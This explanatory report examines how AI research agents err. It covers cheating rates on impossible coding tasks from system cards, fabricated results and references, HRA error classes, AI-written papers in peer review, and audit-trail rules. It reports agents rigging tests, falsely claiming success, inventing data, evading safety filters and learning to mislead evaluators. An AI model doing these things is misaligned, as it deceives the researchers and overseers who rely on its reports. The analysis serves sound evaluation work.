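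The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes one system in the study that stated an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, a figure that does not appear to be public. Another listed 24 references and claimed to have verified them all, though several links were dead. Agents often make things up after a search fails. An agent that plans to analyse a database but cannot access it may fill the empty section with made-up material. Philip Smith's superior did much the same with the missing body weights at Industrial Bio-Test.

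The agents in the NeurIPS experiment behaved better. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant case of hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive early claims when the evidence contradicted them, which surprised the researchers. Of the 11 colleagues who had answered a question about this in advance, 7 had expected cherry-picking or similar abuses. In five cases, a helper copy of the model invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five. The improvement could come from the newer model, those instructions or the kind of task. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which.

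### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers measure dishonesty more directly by giving a model a task that it cannot honestly complete. For example, a coding task might come with tests that contradict each other. The model should report the problem, and the developer counts how often it instead rigs the program to pass them. Anthropic publishes such rates in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks.

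| Claude model | Cheating rate when told not to cheat | Cheating rate with no special instruction | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 45.0% | 32.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% | 20.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 20.0% | 37.5% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27.5% | 40.0% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | 45.0% | 7.5 |

Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit about 40 attempts per cell. If that is right, the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% is only three attempts and could easily be chance. The effect of the instruction on Opus 4.7 is too large to put down to chance. Telling a model not to cheat therefore takes little effort but doesn't work reliably. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, also gives cheating rates for impossible tasks that a model attempts by operating a computer screen. The instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from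 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model claimed to have completed an impossible task 29% of the time. Such false claims are particularly harmful in research because they can go straight into a paper's methods section.

None of these rates applies to ordinary work, where most tasks are possible. Suppose 2% of studies cannot be done as specified, because a file is missing or the data cannot answer the question. If agents cheated on 45% of those, 0.9% of all their studies would have dishonest results, or about eight a day for a group that completes 900. If they cheated on 12.5%, it would be about two. The share of impossible tasks matters as much as the cheating rate, and a laboratory can reduce that share by checking the files before the agent starts.

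Both companies have released newer models since. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to use a service illegitimately. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, which made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure is far below 45%, but it covers a narrower kind of misbehaviour in mostly ordinary work and includes only what the monitoring caught, so it does not show that Opus 5 cheats less than Opus 4.7 when a task is impossible.

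Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by giving the model tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

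A made-up example shows how the gap can get so wide. Suppose the longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and the model solves 40% of them honestly, cheats on 30% and fails the other 30%. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so the curve has already crossed the 50% line and the horizon is under 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. The curve then crosses the line beyond the longest task, where there are no data, and a small change in its slope can change the estimated horizon by hundreds of hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 57%, but that assumes the model would have done equally well on those tasks if it had tried honestly.

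Counting cheating as failure makes more sense for someone who wants to know whether an agent can do long tasks properly. It could still underestimate the agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. METR did not consider its June figures robust.

### The missing human comparison

Few of these studies had people do the same task under the same conditions, so they cannot show whether agents make more mistakes than human researchers. Two evaluations listed in Kirgis and colleagues' overview of earlier work do include people. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on research-engineering problems under time limits, and MLE-Bench compares them with the human competitors in data-science contests. But both score results automatically, so they can show who got the better score but not who would have tested a claim properly or reported a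 failure when nobody supplied a scoring rule.

A human control group could change how some of these results look. A person choosing four datasets from a list of 20 meaningless names might well take the first four too, with little else to go on. Human researchers also choose results by test score, and most would struggle to answer a NeurIPS question in six days. The authors who graded the agents had spent months on their own questions. Three failures in four attempts might not be unusual for new research ideas.

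A laboratory deciding whether to replace its analysts with agents needs to know how agents' error rates compare with people's, as does a regulator deciding whether agents' studies need stricter rules than human ones. The comparison matters less when deciding whether to check for invented data. If an agent substitutes it for real data in even a few per cent of its studies, whoever receives them needs a check that catches it, however often people do the same. A fair test would give agents and people the same question, data, budget and deadline, and would hide from the graders who wrote each paper. It would also need to include ordinary tasks, because most of the studies so far used tasks that were unusually hard or designed to expose a particular fault.

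## Classifying agent errors with the methods of human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make particular errors at work. Nuclear engineers needed these estimates because a risk assessment that covers only pumps and valves leaves out the operator who closes the wrong valve. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2010), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, date the field to the 1960s, when analysts treated a person like any other part of the system. The field's classes of error help classify the errors of research agents, but its figures for human error don't apply to agents, and nobody yet has comparable figures for them.

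### How the nuclear industry predicts operator error

Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They define an error as any action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, whoever is to blame. An operator makes an error of omission by leaving out a step and an error of commission by doing a step wrongly. They list three kinds of commission error separately because the causes often differ: doing something that nobody should have done at all, doing a step out of order, and doing a step too early or too late.

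An analyst who uses THERP breaks a job into small steps and looks up the probability of each error in tables. The tables have entries for misreading a meter, skipping a valve in a written sequence and failing to notice a colleague's mistake. The analyst then adjusts the probabilities for conditions such as stress and combines them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an operator skips a step 1% of the time and a checker misses the omission 10% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the step is left undone in 0.1% of jobs. THERP also has formulas for errors that are not independent.

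Swain and Guttmann had little data from real plants, so they extrapolated most of their probabilities from related measurements or relied on their own judgement, which they called "a regrettable state of affairs". The method spread anyway. In a 2006 comparison of such methods, NASA reported that the Space Shuttle's risk assessment used THERP's quick version for about 80% of its roughly 200 human errors.

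The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, needs less work. The analyst chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a base rate of error, and then picks from 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it can raise the error rate, and the analyst judges how fully the condition applies on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is:

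error probability = base rate × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives time pressure a multiplier of 11. Suppose people get a task wrong 2% of the time in good conditions, and the analyst rates the shortage of time at 0.4. The estimated error rate is then 0.02 × ((11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1) = 0.10. A second analyst who rated the same shortage at 0.8 would get 0.18. If several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies by one bracketed term for each.

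For harder tasks, the formula can give an error probability above 1. The industry briefing note *Human reliability analysis* gives a base rate of 0.16 for complex tasks that demand a lot of understanding and skill. Maximum time pressure would raise this to 1.76, so the analyst has to cap the result at 1. The method is therefore better for comparing two ways of doing a job than for predicting how often either will go wrong.

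THERP covers an operator's actions much more thoroughly than the operator's thinking. Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) is meant to correct this. According to NASA, it has 15 types of task, 13 kinds of error and nine conditions for calculating probabilities, and it traces a chain of causes behind each error. An analyst can therefore separate how an error looks from why it happened. NASA's comparison listed no independent validation of CREAM's probabilities.

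The psychologist James Reason also sorted errors by cause. In a slip, a person intends the right action but does something else, such as pressing the button next to the right one. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. A mistake is a faulty plan that the person carries out correctly. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without intending harm. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that later researchers have widely adopted this classification. Their review places lapses among failures of planning, although Reason attributed them to memory.

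### Placing agent errors in the human classes

The table lists five errors from the experiments on research agents with the nearest human class for each. The categories for an error's outward form come from THERP, and those for its cause come from Reason.

| Agent error | Outward form | Nearest cause | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using part of the data without saying so | Commission, then omission | Violation (the shortcut) and lapse (the missing disclosure) | Fairly well |
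| Claiming success after a failure | Commission | Mistake or violation | Well, if the log shows what the agent had seen |
| Passing a test by cheating | Commission | Violation | In outward form; the cause is disputed |
| Choosing whatever comes first in a list | Often no error in a single run | Slip | In outward form only |
| Inventing a result | Commission | None | No class |

A human programmer might test code on a small sample, forget to switch back to the full dataset and write the paper as if the full dataset had been used. An agent that doesn't disclose its use of a subsample may have made a similar mistake. In some of the experiments, agents forgot earlier decisions in long projects, which looks like a lapse. A laboratory could check whether forgetting is the cause by comparing projects of different lengths. If agents disclose their subsamples in short projects but not in long ones,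 where the decision is far back in the record, forgetting is a likely cause. If they fail to disclose them just as often in short projects, the laboratory should look for another cause.

A false claim of success can have at least three causes, and reviewers can often use the execution log to tell them apart. If the agent never checked its output, it omitted a step. If it checked but misread a falling score as an improvement, it made a mistake of interpretation. If it correctly described an error message in its notes and then reported success, the claim looks more like a violation. The sentence in the paper would be the same in all three cases, but the fixes differ. A mandatory check would deal with the omission, and clearer output might prevent the misreading. Neither would help much with an agent that had already described the failure correctly.

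Choosing the first items in a list resembles a slip that Swain and Guttmann describe, in which an operator uses the wrong control because it is close to the right one and has a very similar label. But the operator meant to use the other control, whereas Agent Laboratory, which usually took the first four of 20 datasets, may not have been following a plan to select others. Each of its selections was also acceptable on its own, since any four datasets could be a reasonable sample. The fault appears only in a comparison of many runs, nearly all of which made the same selection. THERP and HEART assign a probability to a failure in a particular task, so they have no natural place for a bias that is visible only across tasks.

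Invented results are the hardest agent errors to classify. Swain and Guttmann limit their methods to people who mean to do the right thing, so THERP would not cover the made-up body weights at Industrial Bio-Test, where the man who invented them knew that nobody had weighed the rats. But a language model produces true and false figures by the same process of predicting likely text, and it may have no separate record of which ones it found in a source. The closest human parallel is confabulation, a symptom of some brain injuries in which patients fill gaps in memory with false details that they believe. Human reliability analysis has no class for confabulation because it assumes healthy, trained staff.

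A laboratory can still count fabrications, note what came before each one, such as a failed search, and record which ones it caught. Swain and Guttmann call an error "recovered" if someone or something corrects it before it does harm. By that definition, the five results that helper agents fabricated or misreported in the NeurIPS experiment were recovered errors, because the main agent caught them all.

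### Whether a violation needs intention

A model that rigs a program to pass contradictory tests behaves like a person committing a violation. Reason's definition of a violation requires the person to break the rule deliberately, and nobody knows whether a model does anything deliberately. Under a strict reading, no agent error would count as a violation, and an analyst would have to classify the cheating as a mistake. The usual remedy for mistakes is better information, but a model that cheats on an impossible task may already have all the information it needs.

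Swain and Guttmann avoid the problem by counting some deliberate rule-breaking as error and looking for its cause in the work situation before they blame the worker. In one of their examples, a plant's managers have harshly penalised operators for shutting the reactor down unnecessarily, so the operators loosen the settings that would trigger a shutdown. A coding model rewarded in training for passing tests is in a comparable position when the tests contradict each other. In both cases, an investigator can identify the pressure and remove it without determining what the operator or model was thinking.

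A working definition could therefore drop intention and rely on what an investigator can observe. An agent commits a violation if its instructions contained a rule, it could have followed the rule or reported that it couldn't, and it did neither. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 12.5% of attempts when instructed not to, and those cases count as violations under this definition. It cheated in 45% of attempts without that instruction, and those cases are less clear. The model might have broken an unstated rule, or it might have misunderstood the task and assumed that the user wanted passing tests above all.

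The large drop between those two rates shows that the instruction changed the model's behaviour, but the remaining cheating may still have been unintentional. Wording also changes choices that no rule governs, such as which of two accuracy measures Agent Laboratory reported. A similar caution applies to the word "lies", which *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses for GPT-5.5's false claims to have finished an impossible task. Because the task was impossible, any claim to have finished it was false, whether or not the model had detected its failure.

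Intention matters more for assigning blame, which would fall on a person or a company. The observable definition is enough for predicting and preventing errors. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to accept the agent's report of failure as a finished job.

### The conditions that raise error rates

Swain and Guttmann argue that most errors in well-organised work come from the situation. If maintenance staff ignored a written procedure, Swain and Guttmann would first ask whether it was awkward to use. The same approach suits agents, because a laboratory can change the files, instructions and software but usually cannot change the model. The software that let an agent see test scores while it chose its best experiment is an example of a badly designed situation.

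However, many of the particular conditions differ. The next table lists some of HEART's conditions, the largest effect on people that Bell and Williams give for each, and a possible counterpart in an agent's work.

| Condition | Largest effect on people | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | × 17 | A task unlike anything in the training data |
| Shortage of time | × 11 | A tight limit on running time or spending |
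| Distraction or interruption | × 4 | Irrelevant text among the files it reads |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | × 3 | Conflicting instructions or ambiguous column headings |
| Low point of the day, around 3 a.m. | × 2.4 | None |
| Strong emotional stress | × 2 | None |
| Lost sleep | × 1.2 for every 24 hours | None |

HEART's multipliers for people don't carry over to the counterpart conditions in agents. Shortage of time, for instance, has one of the largest multipliers, yet both Claude agents in the NeurIPS experiment cut their exploration short with time and money to spare, making the kind of hasty judgement that people make under pressure. An analyst who applied HEART to them would have rated the shortage of time near zero and predicted careful work.

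Four conditions that HEART was not built for appear to matter a great deal for agents, and one is the wording of the instructions. The order in which the instructions mentioned two accuracy measures largely determined whether Agent Laboratory reported one or both. Changing the order would probably not affect a trained analyst in this way.

Visible scores are another factor that can multiply an agent's error rate. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores, it chose from the easiest datasets 2.6 times as often as when it could not. Working at 3 a.m. raises a person's error rate by about the same factor. The 2.6 figure comes from one system and one artificial task, so it is an example of how to measure such a multiplier and not a value to reuse.

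Context length, the amount of text the model has to take into account at once, probably matters too. Agents lost track of their instructions as projects went on, but none of those studies varied length while keeping everything else the same. Longer projects also tend to be harder, so there is no separate multiplier for length yet.

The last of the four is whether the task is possible at all. HEART allows for difficult tasks, but plant operators aren't normally asked to do impossible ones, such as opening a valve that doesn't exist, and an operator who was would probably call someone. Agents sometimes fake success instead. Bowkis and colleagues write that faults such as overselling incomplete work and exploiting the scoring rule appear to get worse as tasks get harder, with impossible tasks as the extreme. This is another reason to check the files before the agent starts.

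### Why a base rate expires with the model

HEART's figures have lasted because people change slowly. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and other sources from three decades and found 180 papers with data good enough to use. They kept 32 of the 38 original conditions and multipliers, revised six and added two. In several cases they kept a multiplier only because no new evidence contradicted it, but human biology has not changed since 1985 in any way that would make the old evidence irrelevant.

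Retraining a language model to improve one behaviour can affect others that the developer never tested. In results published by Anthropic, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both cheated on impossible coding tasks at a rate of 45.0% when given no special instruction. When told not to cheat, Opus 4.6 still did so at a rate of 37.5%, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.7. Leaving out the instruction therefore multiplied the rate by 1.2 for Opus 4.6 and by 3.6 for Opus 4.7. Chance could account for part of the difference, but an analyst would have had poor grounds for applying the multiplier measured on Opus 4.6 to its successor.

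A model's base rate also means something different from a person's. HEART's rates average over many operators on many occasions. A model version is more like one worker with thousands of copies, and its failures may be concentrated in particular inputs. A person who misreads 2% of dates will probably misread different dates on different days. A model with the same rate might misread every date in one unusual format and no others. If the next laboratory writes all its dates in that format, the model's error rate there will be 100%, even though the version hasn't changed.

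Error rates are easier to measure for agents than for humans. If the true rate is about 2%, a laboratory needs roughly 750 trials to estimate it to within one percentage point, and a group of agents that completes 900 studies a day could run those in a day. But someone has to prepare tasks with known answers, and each condition needs its own set of trials. A reliability handbook for agents would be closer to a repeated test, which a laboratory needs anyway to qualify a model, than to THERP's printed tables.

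Parts of such a method exist. DEFT lists 14 types of failure for agents that write reports from published sources, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular job will go wrong. METR's time-horizon curves give probabilities based on task length, but length is only one relevant condition, and the curves don't distinguish an honest failure from a fabricated result.

Papers that combine language models with human reliability analysis often have a purpose other than classifying agent errors. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to help an analyst find a human operator's error rate in a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission database. An expert reviews the model's suggestions before the system looks up the rate. The procedure does not estimate how often a research agent would fail.

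*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate the control-room crews in the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to correct its false diagnosis, close to the historical 138. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because a supervising model gives the agents hidden corrections when they depart from historically plausible behaviour, for example by recovering too soon. The need for those corrections suggests that models don't automatically make the errors that people made.

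### Alien mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, call errors that don't resemble human ones "alien mistakes". They worry that reviewers will miss these mistakes, even ones that would be easy to correct. In their example, an agent designs a test for scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues its own goal. The agent names the file scheming_test.py. If the model under test sees the name, it may work out that it is being tested and behave well. The test would then give a reassuring result for the wrong reason, and a reviewer who read the method and checked the statistics might never look at the file name.

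They add that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people to notice. An agent could therefore give a test away through its writing style, even if the file name is neutral, and a human reviewer could not find that leak by reading more carefully.

The file name is a hypothetical example, though, and the underlying fault is familiar. Medical researchers hide from staff which patients receive the real drug, because staff can reveal it unintentionally. People who write tests for AI models also leave clues, such as unusually tidy files. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that file name, but might well give the model the same information in another way.

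Most of the known errors of research agents also look much like human errors. The agents stopped exploring too soon, drew general conclusions from small experiments, preferred easy datasets and picked methods by their test scores. Human graders recognised the faults in both NeurIPS papers, and a reviewer used to the work of hurried students would know where to look for such errors.

That evidence is biased toward the errors researchers think to test for. Luo and colleagues designed their experiments around known human malpractices, and human experts helped settle the categories in DEFT, so an error nobody had imagined would be less likely to appear in either study. The evidence so far shows that human-like errors are common, but it can't rule out that agents also often make errors unlike human ones.

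The agents' errors may be more unusual in combination than individually. A person who can repair crashing machines overnight and run hundreds of experiments would rarely ignore a page limit, yet both NeurIPS agents exceeded theirs. Reviewers of human work save time by assuming that someone who handles the difficult parts well has also handled the easy parts. With an agent, they would have to check the easy parts too, and software can do much of that with little effort.

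Swain and Guttmann admitted that no analyst can anticipate every unnecessary thing a human operator might do to a plant, and called this the weak link of their field. They also recommended paying attention to harmless errors, such as spilling coffee on the floor instead of the control panel, because the next spill may do damage. A laboratory could treat an agent's oddities the same way. For example, if someone notices a revealing file name, a short script can give every test file a neutral name before the laboratory tests the next model.

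## Judging research by its write-up

Most people who use a study never see its data or code, so they judge from the paper how careful the work was. They take clear prose as a sign that somebody thought the argument through, and a complete methods section as a sign that somebody kept notes. Apt citations, stated caveats and tidy figures also count as signs of care. Each of these used to take time and knowledge, and people who skimped on the experiment often skimped on the paper too, although none of these features makes a result true.

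### Polish as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a polished paper comes from a careful study. Suppose that 70% of studies are careful, and that 90% of careful studies and 30% of careless ones produce a polished paper. Out of 100 studies, 63 would be careful and polished, and 9 would be careless and polished. A reader of a polished paper can therefore be 87.5% confident (63/72) that the study was careful.

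Now suppose everyone writes with a language model, so that 98% of careful studies and 95% of careless ones come out polished. The reader's confidence that a polished study was careful is then 68.6/(68.6 + 28.5), or about 71%, compared with 70% before opening the paper.

Polish became weaker evidence because the ratio between the two rates fell from 3 to about 1.03. If the models had helped only careful researchers, raising their rate to 98% and leaving the other at 30%, polish would have become slightly better evidence than before (88%). For research agents, the two rates may be very close, since the same model writes the paper whatever happened in the experiment.

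Clumsy writing also stops being a useful sign of careless research. At the old rates, an editor who rejected every unpolished paper would have removed 21 of the 30 careless studies, along with 7 careful ones. At the new rates, the same policy would remove one or two of the 30.

### How the signal changed in real papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They built a detector by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, and used it to find later papers written with a language model's help. They scored each text for complexity, which rises with sentence and word length. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference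 by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of language model use, but with a lower chance in papers that had them. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

This is worse than the Bayes example, in which polish only stops being informative. For polish to count against a paper, careless work has to be polished more often than careful work. Researchers with little to report may let the model write more of the paper, but the study can't show why the reversal happened. Its detector was run only on abstracts and would miss text that people had edited heavily. Preprints posted in spring 2024 also had little time to get published, although the pattern held after adjustment for month and field. The data end before the more capable reasoning models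 arrived.

Citations are harder to interpret, partly because citing a book doesn't show that anyone read it. Authors who had started using language models cited books more often and chose slightly newer works, which Kusumegi and colleagues take as a sign of broader reading. But the team counted only citations it could confirm as real and is studying invented ones separately, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

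Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on the writing will judge papers by the authors' reputations and institutions. That would replace a weak check on the work with a check on its authors, which is of little use when an agent did the research.

### What editors still notice

Editors at one journal have continued to distinguish between papers despite the rise of AI-assisted writing. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and papers with AI-assisted writing accounted for nearly all of the rise. Editors rejected 69.6% of the most heavily AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% of papers with little or no AI writing. The editors probably didn't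 know which papers were AI-written.

The gap looks even larger at the next stage, where 3.2% of the heavily AI-written papers were invited to revise, compared with 11.9% of the others. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the heavily AI-written papers. About a third of those sent to review were still awaiting a decision, probably because they were newer, compared with only 6% of the others. Among papers with a decision after review, about 15% of the heavily AI-written ones and 23% of the others were invited to revise.

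The figures also don't show that AI writing makes a paper worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant. Heavy AI use may mostly indicate who is submitting. In *Think differently*, Thiel (2026) also offers other interpretations of the findings and argues that AI does not cause every problem in academic publishing.

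The two studies also disagree about what good writing is. Both use the Flesch score, a standard measure of readability, and both find that AI-assisted text scores as harder to read. Kusumegi and colleagues call such text complex, and found that complexity was associated with success in ordinary preprints. Gartenberg and colleagues call it poor writing, and found that editors rejected it more often. The AI-written abstracts also had some apparent strengths, since they hedged less and gave more specifics, such as numbers. Readers who take a specific, confident statement as a sign that the writer knows the data could easily be misled.

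Experts who read for content can still catch weak work, but that takes time, and Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired." AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes the consequences: more papers per reviewer, shorter deadlines and a wider pool of possibly less experienced reviewers. The conference kept all its human reviewers and added AI-generated reviews without scores or recommendations.

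### AI-generated papers that passed peer review

Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent, as they report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026). The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the AI system's papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, which were high enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as planned.

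That result is weaker than it sounds. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so acceptance was not strong evidence of quality. People had also picked the three papers from a larger batch, partly by checking that the code ran and did what the paper claimed, so the reviewers never saw the papers that had failed that check. The team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. On the other hand, Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* notes that the system relies on existing models such as GPT-4o, which is now old.

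Another agent, Carl, had a paper accepted at an ICLR 2025 workshop, according to R&D World. One of its developers said that peer review builds credibility for automated researchers as it does for human ones. Peer review can do this only if reviewers would have rejected a careless paper that looked the same.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested how much a paper's appearance reveals. They had three commercial coding agents, Claude Code (Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5), write 117 computer-science papers at about $9 per paper. An AI reviewer scored each paper after seeing only the paper itself. The researchers then compared the papers with the agents' files.

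| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures per paper | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Score from the paper alone (0 to 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Papers whose results or settings did not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Claude Code's papers were the longest, had the most figures and scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, but they were six times as likely as Codex's to contain results or settings that did not match the files. When AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. The paper alone was still some guide, since Kimi Code came last on both appearance and honesty. But Kimi Code's papers also had the most equations and theorems, which many readers take as signs of rigour. Zhang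 and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference, though they knew agents had written them all.

The AI reviewer also had trouble judging human papers. By the researchers' reading of its reviews, it favoured accepting 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a favourable review raises the chance that a paper was accepted only to 41%. Lu and colleagues' automated reviewer also accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers, from an experiment at a different conference, was 17%.

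### Selection for approval

In debates about automating AI safety research, "slop" often means work with flaws so subtle that it is hard to tell from good work. The everyday sense is broader and covers any low-grade AI output. Obviously bad work does little harm because readers throw it away, but finding the flaw in subtler slop can take longer than redoing the work. Whether something is slop in the narrower sense depends on the reader, since an expert may immediately see a flaw that a newcomer would miss.

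An agent can produce slop without intending to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback rewards a model for looking correct to the people who judge it. Where their judgement is unreliable, the errors that survive are ones they don't notice. Filtering has the same effect without training. A laboratory that runs an agent ten times and submits the paper its reviewers like best also selects for errors that those reviewers miss.

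Suppose a batch of studies contains 100 errors, 80 visible and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 and miss 26. These rates are invented, but a laboratory can measure its own by planting errors. Training then cuts the visible errors to 8 but does not reduce the subtle ones. Reviewers now find 9.2 of the remaining 28 errors, or 33%, and miss 18.8.

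The work has improved, since fewer errors get through, but the reviewers are now likely to overestimate how good it is. If they still believe they catch 74% of errors, they will infer from finding 9.2 that they missed about three, when they missed almost 19. The improvement also disappears if the laboratory uses its faster agents to produce 38% more studies.

The example assumes that training removes visible errors, but training might only disguise some of them. If 8 of the 72 errors counted as removed had instead become subtle, reviewers would miss 26 errors, as many as before the training.

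An experiment with older models suggests that a persuasive write-up could disguise flawed research. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people prefer. The researchers found that an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. They then rewarded a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The evaluators' tendency to approve wrong work grew much less than under the imperfect reward. The tasks were question answering and programming, so the size of the effect may differ for research.

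Human scientists also learn what referees object to and fix that first. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that this pressure is stronger on AI-generated research, and they concede that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. The pressure should be weaker where developers can reward something other than approval, such as a working program. It matters most for judgements that cannot be tested this way, such as whether an experiment is strong enough to support its conclusion.

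### Replacing the lost signs

One reply is to replace free prose with a structured report that makes the agent answer fixed questions, such as how many runs it made, which data it left out, and where it departed from its plan. An agent that hides something then has to give a false answer, which is easier to prove than an omission. But agents can fill in forms as fluently as they write prose. Zhang and colleagues told their agents to put their plans in a structured file, yet 18% to 33% of the papers, depending on the agent, still had experiments that didn't match the plan or the paper.

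Supporters of structured reports would have to show that careful and careless studies produce clearly different answers. In the Bayes example, the ratio between the two rates would have to be much closer to 3 than to 1. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better presentation will be enough, because human judgement is limited, but they suggest a suitable kind of test, which uses tasks that experts can grade reliably and non-experts can't. The reports help if non-experts who use them come closer to the experts' verdicts than non-experts who read ordinary papers.

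Another proposal is to link every claim in a paper to the file or source that supports it. This makes false claims riskier, because anyone can follow the link and see whether the number is there. It could expose many of the mismatches in Kimi Code's papers. Codex's papers usually reported accurate numbers, but 41% had too few experiments, so links would help much less with them. Supporters would have to show that the links cover conclusions as well as numbers, and that readers open them, because links that nobody opens only make a paper look careful, and an agent can add them without effort.

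Developers could also train models to state how uncertain they are. Caveats alone aren't enough, since they didn't make up for the weak experiments in the two NeurIPS papers. A probability is easier to check. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 claims it is 80% sure of turn out to be true. The training has to reward accuracy, because a model trained on approval may learn to state whatever level of confidence pleases its readers. But for many research judgements, nobody has a reliable answer to score the model against.

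Calibration isn't enough either. If a model assigned a 70% probability of being careful to every study in the Bayes example, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the reader wouldn't learn which studies were careful. Developers would have to show that a model assigns low confidence mainly to studies that later turn out to be wrong, including studies of questions that were still open when they trained it.

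## Checking the records and rerunning the analysis

Linking a paper's claims to its files helps only if the files are reliable records. Regulated science has detailed rules about records because an inspector who arrives two years after an experiment has little else to rely on. Regulators summarize these rules with the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Stan Woollen, an FDA official, coined it in the 1990s. Later guidance extended it to ALCOA+, which adds complete, consistent, enduring and available.

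### Audit trails and reconstruction

Software can overwrite a number without leaving a trace, whereas a crossed-out weight on paper stays readable. Part 11 of Title 21, which FDA issued in 1997, therefore requires audit trails for electronic records kept under the agency's other rules. An audit trail is a secure, time-stamped history of every entry, change and deletion. A change must leave the earlier value readable, and the laboratory must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The computer must generate the trail independently, so that the person who edits a weight does not also write the history of the edit.

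An inspector can use these records to reconstruct a study. For example, the inspector can recalculate a group's average weight in the final report from the individual weights, then trace one rat's weight back to the original balance reading. If the audit trail shows that someone changed that weight from 310 to 340 grams three weeks later, the inspector looks for the reason, which Good Laboratory Practice requires the laboratory to record.

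Agents make some of this easier and some of it harder.

| Principle | What it asks of a laboratory | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows who made each entry | Easier to name the model version behind each step, harder to name a responsible person |
| Legible | A later reader can read and understand it | Easier to read any one line, harder to read all of them |
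| Contemporaneous | Staff make the entry when they make the observation | Easier, because software can time-stamp every command |
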